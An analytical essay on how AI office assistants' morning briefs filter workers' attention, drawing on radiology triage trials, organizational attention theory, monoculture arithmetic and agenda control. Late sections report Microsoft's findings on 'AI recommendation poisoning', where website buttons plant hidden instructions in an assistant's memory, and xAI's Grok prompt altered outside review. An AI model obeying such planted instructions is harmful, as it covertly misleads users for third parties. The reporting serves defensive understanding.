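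In a Singapore experiment, eight radiologists read the same 1,054 X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and, after a four-week break, in the AI's order with drafted reports. The median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and even the normal X-rays came back much sooner. The experiment can't separate the effect of sorting from that of drafting, and its times run from the start of a reporting session, so they aren't patients' actual waits. It does show that low-priority items don't have to wait longer if the software frees enough time and the reader spends it on the rest of the queue. In the Copilot trial, by contrast, people with more time opened fewer emails.

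The radiologists in Singapore deleted at least one of the AI's suggested findings from 46.7% of the reports but added a finding the AI had missed to only 3.1%. The software may have suggested too many findings, or the radiologists may have found its omissions harder to spot, as the LLM judges did with doctors' notes.

### Faster reading without faster treatment

The best-designed of these studies measured more than reading times. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 93,326 X-rays at five hospital groups in England. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted radiologists to suspicious X-rays so that they could read those first. On the other days, it sent no alerts. Radiologists could see the AI's markings on the images every day, so the trial tested the effect of priority alone, as the search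 experiment did by moving the same summary up or down a page.

The alerts cut the median time to a report from 47.0 hours to 34.1. But the median time to a CT scan, the next step in finding a cancer, was 53 days with or without them. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woznitza and colleagues do not report separate times for flagged and unflagged X-rays, so the unflagged ones could have been delayed without this showing in the overall figure.

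They suggest that the hospitals had too little capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study, members of the same team had radiographers read X-rays straight away and send suspicious cases for a same-day CT scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Similarly, if Dana has no crew free until the shutdown, the valve could be at the top of her brief every morning and still not be repaired.

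Radiologists also didn't always act on what the software marked. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software had marked as abnormal and the radiologist had reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both had found something abnormal. In some of these cases, the software may have marked something unrelated to the cancer.

Patients' messages to their doctors resemble an employee's inbox more closely than X-rays do. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* describes a study by the Southern California Permanente Medical Group in which software identified high-priority messages with 81% accuracy and responses came nearly 17 hours sooner. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many messages were urgent. If one in five were, software that flagged nothing would be right 80% of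 the time. *Developing artificial intelligence to help prioritise patient portal messages* describes a system at NYU Langone Health that also shortened response times for the most urgent messages. Neither result shows whether other patients waited longer, or whether the software missed urgent messages among theirs.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether a workplace assistant changed what employees considered important. The closest, *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), tested INA, an assistant that asks people what they intend to do on their computer and alerts them when they drift away from it. Many of the 22 participants interviewed said the alerts had helped them do what they intended. Participants chose their own tasks, so the study shows alerts helping people keep to a priority they already had. It did not test an assistant that suggests priorities,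 as a morning brief can.

A direct test would recruit office staff at industrial plants who have not used an assistant before, and randomly assign whole plants, because people at the same plant talk to each other. There would be three groups:

- a maintenance-first group, whose brief lists any maintenance items at the top
- a complaints-first group, whose brief contains the items that the assistant would have chosen anyway but lists complaints at the top
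- a waiting group, which gets no brief for three months

Comparing the maintenance-first and complaints-first groups would isolate the effect of order, and comparing both with the waiting group would show the effect of having a brief.

Each week, before people opened that day's brief, the researchers would ask them to name the plant's three most important problems. They would also record which messages people opened and how long each fault report went unread, as hospitals do with scans. Independent judges would read a sample of complete inboxes, with the employees' consent, and list the matters that deserved attention. The researchers could then ask those employees which of these they had heard about. Finally, they would use the plant's repair schedule to see what people decided.

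How many people would this take? Suppose 30% of the complaints-first group and 45% of the maintenance-first group name maintenance among their three problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. That comes to about 160. Assigning whole plants raises the number because colleagues' answers resemble each other. With eight participants per plant and a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' answers, it rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to 272 people, or 34 plants per group.

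Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 30% to 35%, would need a much larger trial, with about 2,300 people in each group and roughly 7,000 in total. Microsoft and its partner firms have already run a trial of about that size, the Copilot trial, with 7,137 people. Adding a weekly question about priorities would have produced the first direct evidence, though not the judges' list of what people missed.

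To avoid the problem that Facebook's emergency measures caused, the vendor would have to keep the same version of the assistant throughout the experiment, as the software company did in the English X-ray trial. The researchers would also need to protect people from harm by only reordering the items in a brief, never removing any, and leaving safety warnings at the top for everyone. A limit on waiting time, like the one in the Hamburg simulation, could alert a supervisor to any fault report that nobody had opened within a few days.

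If the maintenance-first group came to rank maintenance higher and also repaired faults sooner, the order of the brief would have influenced both priorities and decisions. If only the rankings changed, the brief would have worked like the X-ray alerts, which sped up reports but not diagnoses. If the two groups gave the same answers after three months, deadlines, managers and colleagues would probably be setting the agenda, though a trial of this size could miss a small effect.

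## From one worker's attention to an organization's decisions

Even if Dana comes to see the valve as urgent, the plant may not replace it. She can reschedule a repair herself, but replacing every valve of that type takes money that more senior managers control. The valve has to become one of the things those managers spend their limited time on, which researchers call organizational attention. An assistant can affect whether that happens through what Dana notices, what her colleagues notice, what reaches her superiors and what goes on their meeting agendas.

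### Information uses up attention

Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." He illustrated this with his neighbors' pair of rabbits, which bred, observing that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces this passage and others from his essay, including one in which he suggests that his friends work out what their newspaper costs them if they count the time they spend reading it.

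He argued that the burden falls mostly on the recipient. An email that takes a minute to read uses 20 minutes of an organization's time if it goes to 20 people, however quickly the sender wrote it.

Simon drew from this the design rule that a new computer or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. *Information and Attention* quotes the same essay, including his complaint that designers start by asking what information a system will supply. He thought the crucial question was how much it would withhold from the rest of the organization.

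Dana's brief easily passes this test, since it reduces 120 messages to five lines. But assistants also write messages. According to Google's *Create content, schedule events and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), its assistant can compose an email from meeting notes and send it. If ten planners each had an assistant send one extra daily update to the other nine, they would receive 90 more messages a day in total.

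Simon's rule also covers only volume. He wanted organizations to allocate attention efficiently as well, and that depends on which messages the assistant withholds.

### How a firm distributes attention

William Ocasio, a management researcher, built on Simon's work to explain why firms act on some matters and ignore others. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), he defined attention as noticing and interpreting issues and answers, and spending time and effort on them. Issues are problems, opportunities and threats, and answers are the available responses, such as projects and routines. His theory has three principles:

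1. Focus of attention: what decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on, and they can focus on only a few at a time.
2. Situated attention: what they focus on depends on the situation they are in.
3. Structural distribution of attention: the firm's rules, resources and relationships determine which people, issues and answers come together in which situations.

Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues as evidence for the second principle. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but least where there was a single piece of litter, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering.

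Ocasio's main example from business is a committee meeting. Holding it at a factory makes production problems more prominent than holding it at headquarters. The meeting's agenda and length affect which issues the members consider and how much effort they put into finding answers.

A morning brief is also a channel of this kind. It supplies the few items Dana can focus on. It changes her situation, because she now starts the day with a list on a screen, whereas a walk through the plant might take her past the valve. If her employer gives everyone the same assistant, it also changes the structure. Much of what reached Dana used to depend on who reports to whom, and now it also depends on the assistant's selection rules.

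Ocasio offered his model as a set of connected concepts, not a finished theory, so it can help identify where an assistant could matter but not predict how much. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* lists control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives as influences on attention. Of these, an assistant mainly changes communication. If Dana's bonus depends on keeping the equipment running, she has a reason to look for faults that her brief leaves out.

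### Selling an issue to superiors

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, who study organizations, use the term "issue selling" for what employees do to draw their superiors' attention to an issue and influence how they understand it. In their view, no issue is important in itself, so whether the plant's managers spend time on the valve depends partly on how well somebody makes the case.

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, studied how middle managers decide whether to raise an issue at all. The favorable signs that managers named most often were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a 2001 study in which 42 managers at a nonprofit hospital recalled trying to get top managers' attention. In their 82 accounts, they stressed how they packaged an issue, whom they involved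 and when they raised it. The accounts show what managers believe works, which may differ from what actually works.

An assistant can interfere with all three. Dana might open her memo with a photograph of the valve and the cost of a failure, but her manager's assistant could reduce it to "Dana requests valve budget." She might get three colleagues to write in support, but the assistant could merge the four messages into one line. She might send the memo an hour before the budget meeting, but an assistant that checks mail every few hours could deliver it after the meeting.

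What managers see affects what they are willing to champion. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment in which 2,000 managers in the US and UK watched a video about AI's productivity benefits, a video about AI displacing workers, or an unrelated video. The displacement video reduced their intention to adopt AI and advocate for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If intentions follow a bell curve, an average manager would drop to about the 31st to 34th percentile. The experiment measured only intentions, and a video makes a stronger case than a line in a brief, so a brief probably has a much smaller effect.

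### Ten planners and one filter

Suppose a company has ten plants that use the same type of valve, and a technician's fault report goes to all ten planners. Each planner has a 30% chance of overlooking it. If they err independently, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, about 6 in a million. If one filter screens reports for all ten planners and has the same 30% chance of overlooking this one, the probability that they all miss it is 30%.

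Whether ten planners judge separately or share one filter, three of them miss the report on average, so a company that measured each planner's error rate would see no difference. But a shared filter sometimes hides the report from all ten at once, so nobody knows about the fault, whereas with separate judgments somebody does.

Real cases fall in between. Let r be the share of reports for which one common judgment decides for everybody, and suppose that the planners err independently on the rest. The probability that all ten miss a report is

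P = r × 0.3 + (1 − r) × 0.3¹⁰

| r | Probability that all ten miss the report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 30% |

Even a little shared judgment removes most of the protection. If a shared judgment decides one report in a hundred, a complete miss becomes about 500 times as likely.

The shared filter does better when everybody needs the message. If the report warns planners not to send crews to open the valve under pressure, all ten need to see it. Independent readers would all see it 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), compared with 70% for the shared filter.

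Whether a shared filter is safer than separate planners also depends on how many people receive a report. A good shared filter might miss only 5% of reports. Two independent planners would both miss a report 9% of the time, so the filter is safer when a report goes to two people. Three planners would all miss it only 2.7% of the time, so separate planners are safer when it goes to three or more.

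But people don't err independently either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that people share a culture, biases and sources of information. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. Planners with the same training may all skim past "valve stuck again." If common blind spots determined whether planners noticed 5% of reports, ten planners without assistants would all miss 1.5% of reports, and a shared filter that missed only 1% would be an improvement.

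Each planner can also have good reason to adopt a filter that makes the group worse off. Suppose an assistant misses 20% of reports, while a planner who skims misses 30%. Every planner misses fewer reports with the assistant, whatever the others do. But once all ten use the same assistant, the probability that they all miss a given report rises from 6 in a million to 20%.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for hiring in 2021. In their model, two firms each hire one person, using either a private algorithm or a more accurate one that both can share. Under some conditions, both firms choose the shared algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if both used their private ones. Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field "algorithmic monoculture."

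Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of both papers) conclude that critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. One of their arguments is that sharing an algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so as many people find work as before. This argument doesn't apply to briefs, because a hired candidate leaves the market, while a message that appears in one brief can also appear in the other nine. If the ten planners received the same mail, ten identical five-line briefs would cover five matters, while ten different briefs could cover up to 50.

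### Whether a second vendor would help

An employer could try to restore some independence by giving half of its planners a different assistant. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes, using more than 350 LLMs. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

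Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none.

The planners' formula gives a rough idea of what this implies. With 0.75 in place of 0.3 and 20 readers in place of ten, a complete miss rate of 20% corresponds to an r of about 0.26. At that r, all ten planners would miss a fault report about 8% of the time. Using several vendors would then be much safer than using one, but the chance of everyone missing a report would still be far above the 6 in a million for independent readers.

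The 8% probably overstates shared error. All the simulated employers had the same job description, and some of the applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so some of the shared rejections were correct. Rating résumés also differs from sorting mail.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how far the models' errors overlap beyond chance depends on how independence is defined. The 33% baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose each of the three wrong answers. If 70% of wrong guesses went to one answer, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two models guessing independently would still agree 54% of the time when both were wrong (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01).

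The right remedy for the plant depends on why the assistants miss "valve stuck again." If the note is so short that any reader would struggle to see its importance, neither a second vendor nor a return to skimming will help much, and the technician should write longer notes. If the assistants miss it because they were trained on similar data, a person who knows valves might catch it.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining several algorithms into one. In their simulations of a market with 1,000 candidates, employers who each had their own algorithm hired better people than employers who shared one. Employers who shared an average of all the separate algorithms did best. Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether combining them is practical, because somebody has to build and run all the algorithms first.

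An assistant could do something similar by having three models assess each message and showing Dana any message that at least one rated as important. If each model missed 30% of the important messages and their errors were independent, together they would miss 2.7%. With an r of 0.26, they would miss about 10%. The three models would also raise more false alarms, and because the brief has only five lines, some of those would displace important messages.

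Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it reduces exploration. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone. This is presentation bias on a larger scale. If an assistant learned from all ten planners and three of them ignored fault reports, it could stop showing those reports to the other seven, including one who would have recognized the pattern.

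### Who draws up the agenda

Suppose the valve problem does reach the plant's managers, who have money for one of three projects: replacing the valves, upgrading the packing line or buying a new system for handling complaints. Three managers rank them as follows.

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Valves | Packing line | Complaints system |
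| Production | Packing line | Complaints system | Valves |
| Sales | Complaints system | Valves | Packing line |

They vote on two projects, and then on the winner against the third. The valves beat the packing line by two votes to one, the packing line beats the complaints system, and the complaints system beats the valves. No project beats both of the others, so the order of the votes decides the result:

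- If the valves and the packing line go first, the valves win and then lose to the complaints system.
- If the packing line and the complaints system go first, the packing line wins and then loses to the valves.
- If the complaints system and the valves go first, the complaints system wins and then loses to the packing line.

The project held back until the last vote wins every time, so whoever drafts the agenda can decide the outcome, even unintentionally. This power over which options a group considers, and in what order, is called agenda control.

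Managers who think ahead can change the result but can't remove the agenda's influence. In the first of these orders, the maintenance manager can foresee that the valves will lose to the complaints system, the project she likes least. If she instead votes in the first round for the packing line, her second choice, it wins both votes. A different order would still have produced a different winner.

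Circular rankings like these are uncommon. If each manager ranked the projects at random, they would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. In all other cases, one project beats both of the others and wins in any voting order, if it is on the agenda. Leaving a project off the agenda is therefore a more reliable way to control the outcome than changing the order of the votes. If two of the three managers had ranked the valves first, the valves would have won in any voting order, but they would have lost if the agenda had listed only the other two projects.

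In many meetings, people don't vote on anything, but they do run out of time. A one-hour meeting with 15 minutes for each item covers four items. If the valves are fifth on the agenda, the managers postpone them until next week, and may have to postpone them again if the valves are still fifth.

Current assistants draft agendas. Microsoft sells an agent called Facilitator for meetings in Teams. WWT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot enabling human agent teams*, a partner firm's version of Microsoft's announcement, suggests using it "to generate an agenda", record decisions and assign follow-up tasks. Maginative's *Microsoft's AI Teammates are Here* also lists creating agendas among Facilitator's functions, but gives an example in which the agent takes the agenda from the meeting invitation. In that case a person has chosen the items, and the software has no control over the agenda until the meeting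 begins.

Facilitator keeps track of topics and time during a meeting (Rustemeyer, 2025, *Keep meetings focused and productive with Facilitator in Teams*). Microsoft (2026) has also told customers about a feature that posts AI-generated answers in the meeting chat unprompted, which could bring up a topic no participant had raised. Participants can stop this by removing Facilitator from the meeting.

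A draft agenda is easier to correct than a brief because everyone invited can read it and object. But they can notice an omission only if they already know about the missing item. If the valves never appeared in the other managers' briefs, only Dana's manager would notice that the valves weren't on the agenda.

### Whether assistants widen attention

Assistants may also broaden attention. Software that reads everything can bring up items that Dana used to miss when she skimmed her inbox. *Artificial intelligence in adaptive strategy creation and implementation* (2025) uses Ocasio's theory to propose that AI systems trained on a company's own data can broaden the whole company's attention to internal and external developments, let more people take part in strategy, and provide quicker feedback on how a strategy is going.

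An assistant with access to all ten planners' mail could find the same valve fault at six plants, which no planner reading alone could do. But the article on strategy is conceptual and doesn't measure whether companies with such systems noticed more. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 480 words to study how much attention top managers pay to responsible AI, not how AI affects their attention to other matters.

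Assistants may favor matters that are already prominent. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), an opinion article for investors, argues that LLMs learn from financial information dominated by the stocks that attract the most news coverage, trading and discussion. Something similar could happen at a plant, where a customer complaint may produce 30 emails and a sticking valve only one. But this argument is untested, and an employer can instruct an assistant to look for rare faults, which is harder for a tired planner to do.

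Noticing more issues may also make a firm less likely to act on any one of them. Eklund, Raj and Eggers (2025), in *Attention Focus and New Opportunities*, studied how US electric utilities responded when customers and other companies began generating power on a small scale. Managers' attention to this change was less likely to lead to action if they were also attending to a competing issue or to many issues at once. The effect tended to be stronger in smaller firms, which have less attention to divide. If Dana's brief grew from five lines to 15, it might include the valve, but the valve might still not get fixed.

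The objection is therefore strongest for an assistant that finds a few overlooked matters and drops less important ones to make room. The plant trial described earlier could test whether current products do this.

### Whether reporting lines catch what a brief misses

Organizations have long had more than one way to pass on information. If Dana misses the valve note, the technician can tell a supervisor, who can tell the plant manager. But anyone in this chain can also stop the report, as the manager in Pettigrew's study did when he kept information from the board.

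When a report goes to ten planners at the same level, only one needs to notice it, but when it goes up through three levels, all three have to pass it on. If each does so with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the report reaches the top 34% of the time (0.7³). If all three levels use an assistant with the same criteria, a report that gets past the first level gets past the others too, so the shared filter raises the chance of reaching the top to 70%.

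The shared filter stops helping when the fault recurs. If the three people judge each report afresh, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of ten reports reaches the top. If the shared filter treats all ten alike, the chance is still 70%, because a filter that rates the first report as unimportant will rate the rest the same way.

Omissions from a brief can also lead people to stop reporting problems. Dutton and colleagues found that managers look for signs that their superiors are willing to listen. If Dana's brief omits the technician's notes and she never answers them, the technician can't tell that she hasn't seen them. After the third note, he may conclude that she doesn't care about the valve and stop reporting the problem to the supervisor too, even though reporting to the supervisor is supposed to make up for what the brief omits.

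Some organizations also give AI tools to senior consultants and partners to help them respond to problems that junior staff pass up to them, according to *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). The paper also notes that readers without expertise in the subject can't distinguish generative AI's errors from correct output. A plant manager with a background in finance would have no reason to question a summary that called the valve fault minor.

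The best protection is a reporting route that doesn't depend on anyone's brief. If the technician has to enter every fault in the maintenance system, and the system opens a work order after the third report on the same valve, the plant will deal with the valve even if every assistant ranked it last.

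## Who can steer the assistant

The assistant left out the valve note because it was short and contained no request, not because anyone meant to keep it from Dana. But a production manager who wants no stoppages before the shutdown might prefer that she not see it, and so might the firm that sold the valve. Either could try to keep it from her by changing the assistant's instructions or the material it reads.

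### The second face of power

In 1961, the political scientist Robert Dahl published a study of power in New Haven, Connecticut. He examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people influential if they got their proposals through. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected in *Two Faces of Power* that studying decisions misses a second "face" of power, the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they defined "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

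When Dana's managers vote on which project to fund, whoever wins has the kind of power Dahl studied. Someone who keeps the valves off the agenda has the second kind, which leaves no vote for a researcher to examine. An assistant's sorting rules could also be used to keep an issue off the agenda.

Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished power from authority and manipulation. If Dana's manager tells her to put complaints before valves and she agrees with the reasons, the manager has authority. If she disagrees but complies because she fears a bad review, the manager has power. In both cases, she knows what the manager wants and can refuse. If the manager secretly has fault reports removed from her brief, she can't refuse because she doesn't know about it. Bachrach and Baratz called this manipulation and classed it as a form of force because the person has no choice.

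Debnam (1975) pointed out in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept of a nondecision doesn't separate covert control from a general bias that nobody directs. To Dana, a missing note looks the same whether a manager had it removed or the model underrated it, but the remedies differ.

The documented cases below show what people have tried with tools similar to an office assistant's morning brief, including a company's email system, a staff news feed, a public chatbot and buttons on websites. None involves a morning brief itself, so how far the same methods would work on one is a matter of inference.

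### The employer

An employer can decide which sources the assistant reads. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains how an administrator can switch Gmail, Chat, Calendar or Drive on or off as a source for the AI in its office software, either for everyone or for one department. If the administrator turns Chat off, the AI stops searching it. It can still use a chat message that the user points to, but Dana would have to know about the message already. She could switch the AI features off for herself, but she couldn't turn Chat back on.

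An administrator might block the assistant from reading chats for ordinary reasons, such as keeping confidential ones private. But if a plant's technicians report faults by chat, those faults would disappear from the planners' briefs without anyone having decided to leave them out.

Employers can also write instructions for assistants. GitHub's *Organization custom instructions now available* (2025) announced that companies using its coding assistant could set default instructions for all their users. One suggested instruction directs every security question to a particular chat channel. Microsoft's office software lets administrators publish ready-made prompts that reflect "organizational priorities" and see which prompts people use.

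Companies usually steer an assistant to get staff working on what the company needs. But they have also filtered what staff could see or send for other reasons. In May 2025, after protests against its contracts with the Israeli military, Microsoft filtered its own email system. Employees noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" arrived hours late or never. The Intercept (2025) reported that in employees' tests, emails containing "Palestinian" or deliberate misspellings of "Palestine" still got through, as did emails that mentioned Israel.

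Microsoft confirmed that it had acted to reduce the emails. According to *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails'* (Nolan, 2025), the company said that people had sent unsolicited messages to tens of thousands of employees, and that staff who wanted such discussions could join an existing forum. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid called the filter censorship. Microsoft's account explains why it would filter mass mailings, but The Intercept reported that the filter also caught other emails containing the filtered words.

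The filter was crude, so the employees could find it by sending test messages with different words and seeing which ones failed to arrive. An employer who told an assistant to rank a subject low would leave less evidence. The LLM would recognize the subject under any spelling, and every test message would still reach the inbox. The messages would only be missing from the brief, which leaves out most messages anyway.

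Facebook came closer to offering this as a product. Its office communication software, Workplace, showed employees a feed with automatically chosen trending topics. In June 2020, Facebook gave an internal presentation on new Workplace features. The Intercept (2020) reported that one of them let administrators remove and block topics, and that the presentation's example of a topic to block was "unionize". After staff protested, the company apologized for the example and dropped its plans to release the feature, which it said was in early development. The case shows what a vendor thought employers would want, but no employer is known to have used the feature.

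### The vendor

The company that makes an assistant sets its defaults, which apply unless someone changes them. Microsoft pins Copilot Chat by default for most eligible users, which gives the assistant a prominent place on their screens. Google turns on all four sources for its office AI by default, and *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) recommends leaving them on for the best results. Administrators who turn off Gmail as a source may lose AI Inbox, and Google warns that some features may come to require sources that are now optional.

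Google also wants its AI to judge priorities. "It should understand what projects are most important and how to prioritize work," said Yulie Kwon Kim, a Google vice president, according to Help Net Security's *Google's Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026). Google therefore has to decide what evidence of importance the AI should use, regardless of what the employer has specified.

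A vendor has commercial reasons to favor some answers. It could let a suggestion to buy more storage take one of Dana's five lines, or rank notices from its own products above those from a rival's. There seems to be no documented case of this in a workplace brief.

Advertising could strengthen the motive to steer an assistant. Google's privacy policy had ruled out personalized ads based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. Sood (2026) reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that a new version, in effect from October 16, 2026, makes an exception for people who choose to connect that content to Google services that carry personalized ads. The main example is Personal Intelligence, which lets Google's AI search draw on a user's mail and photos. Someone who asks what to do on a trip gets suggestions near the hotel they have booked.

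Google says that connecting the apps is opt-in and that it doesn't base ads directly on the inbox. But *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), by a community group based in Taiwan, quotes a Google help page on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search draws from a user's mail: "That same info may be used to show you ads". Ads can therefore depend on what the AI concludes from an email. According to *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026), disconnecting Gmail doesn't stop this for data that Google has already collected, which the user has to delete separately.

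The exception doesn't apply to most office workers. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says that Google won't use content in its office software for advertising, and Personal Intelligence in Search is for personal accounts. A small business owner who works from a personal Gmail account could be affected if they connect that account to Personal Intelligence.

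The change lets mail influence ads but gives advertisers no say in which mail an assistant ranks first. Still, a company that earns money when people buy things has some reason to prefer a brief that mentions a trip to book over one that mentions a valve. Nobody has shown that any vendor acts on this incentive.

### Grok in May 2025

A clear public case of someone altering an AI assistant's agenda involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on X. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok kept bringing up the widely rejected claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok about a player's statistics and got an answer about the genocide claim.

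xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each question. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's policies. xAI normally reviews changes to the prompt, but it said this process "was circumvented in this incident", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

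xAI reversed the change. It also promised to publish the prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, SpaceDaily reported. It has since posted the prompts online, according to The Decoder (2025), which also noted that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change for an earlier incident in February. The company did not say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Musk had previously accused South Africa's leaders of pushing for a genocide of white people, but that doesn't establish who changed the prompt or why.

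The incident shows that a small change to a model's instructions can alter what it brings up with every user at once, without retraining. People noticed within hours because a political claim is out of place in an answer about baseball. If somebody changed the instructions of Dana's assistant so that contract emails moved up two places, nothing in her brief would look odd, since contracts belong there. Grok's replies were also public, so users could compare them, but Dana can't compare her brief with anyone else's.

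If the vendor published its prompts, as xAI did, Dana's employer could check whether the vendor's instructions mentioned contracts. This would help less if the employer's own administrator had added the instruction.

### Senders

People outside the company can steer an assistant by email. Copilot's prioritization favored mail that required the reader to act, and most of the items in Anthropic's sample brief had a date or a sum of money attached. A salesperson who notices this can end every message with "please confirm by 5 p.m." Commercial senders are already interested. In *Microsoft Today*, on a site for bulk email senders, Touil (2026) discusses what Microsoft's new briefing means for them.

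Writing a message so that the assistant ranks it higher can be honest. The technician could do it too, by adding "can a crew replace this valve before Friday?" to his note, and Dana would be better off. But if everyone does it, a deadline stops being a useful sign of urgency. Suppose 12 of Dana's 120 messages are urgent and all of them contain a deadline, as do 5% of the other 108. A message with a deadline is urgent 69% of the time (12 out of 17.4). If half of the other 108 start to include a deadline, that falls to 18% (12 out of 66), and the assistant needs another sign of urgency.

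Planted instructions go further, because the sender tries to change the assistant's behavior without the user's knowledge. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some companies' websites have a button that offers to summarize a page with the visitor's AI assistant. The button also gives the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Some assistants remember facts about their users between conversations, so if the instruction works, the assistant will treat it as the user's own preference.

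Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such attempts by 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many worked. It found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviors no longer occurred in Copilot. Its most alarming example, in which a finance chief signs a contract worth millions on a planted recommendation, is invented. Microsoft also sells security software, so it benefits if companies worry about these attempts.

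The attempts targeted what assistants recommend, and Microsoft reported none that tried to change the order of a morning brief. But it warned that hidden instructions in emails and documents can also affect an assistant's memory. That matters for a brief because the assistant reads everything that comes in, including mail Dana would have deleted unopened. If a supplier got the assistant to remember it as a trusted source, its sales emails might start to appear in her brief, and its name might come up first when she asked who makes reliable valves. She can guard against this by occasionally checking the assistant's saved memories and deleting any she doesn't recognize.

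### The model's learned leanings

An assistant can also have biases that nobody chose. The models that AlDahoul and colleagues tested favored requesters from some countries over others, and the newsroom system overrated descriptions that sounded technically novel. These biases came from training, in ways the researchers could not trace. Debnam wanted to separate this kind of general bias from covert control.

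Who can correct a bias depends on whether it was instructed or learned. If a manager has told the assistant to rank fault reports low, someone can find the instruction and delete it. If the assistant learned the bias, there is no instruction to delete, so the vendor has to discover the bias by testing and correct it through training or instructions that counteract it. A vendor that finds a learned bias and keeps it because it suits customers is then directing it.

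Some communication researchers think AI systems belong among the parties that set agendas. In a conceptual essay described in the University of Florida's *Use of AI as an integrated entity can help achieve communication goals* (2026), Kiousis and colleagues call AI systems "companions of variable loyalty to human designers". The phrase fits in that a system may do things its maker didn't intend, but it also suggests a motive, and the tests of requests and news items give no evidence of one. A model that consistently underrates short notes would harm Dana in the same way whether or not it had anything resembling a goal.

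### The worker

Dana can also steer the assistant, and nobody has a better right to. She can write instructions, correct its choices and delete what it remembers. But the assistant may not store exactly what she wrote. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Memory* (2025) reports that Copilot combined several of the writer's instructions to make them more concise. It also took the writer's job title and location from the employer's account records. If Dana typed "skip routine equipment messages unless they repeat", a shortened version might drop "unless they repeat", the condition that would keep the assistant from skipping the valve note.

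Even an instruction stored exactly can narrow what reaches her. She might write "skip routine equipment messages" during a busy week and forget about it, and months later the assistant would still treat the technician's note as routine. The effect also compounds with each instruction. If each new one hid 5% of the important messages still getting through, after 12 she would see 54% of the important messages (0.95¹²), although each instruction seemed harmless when she wrote it.

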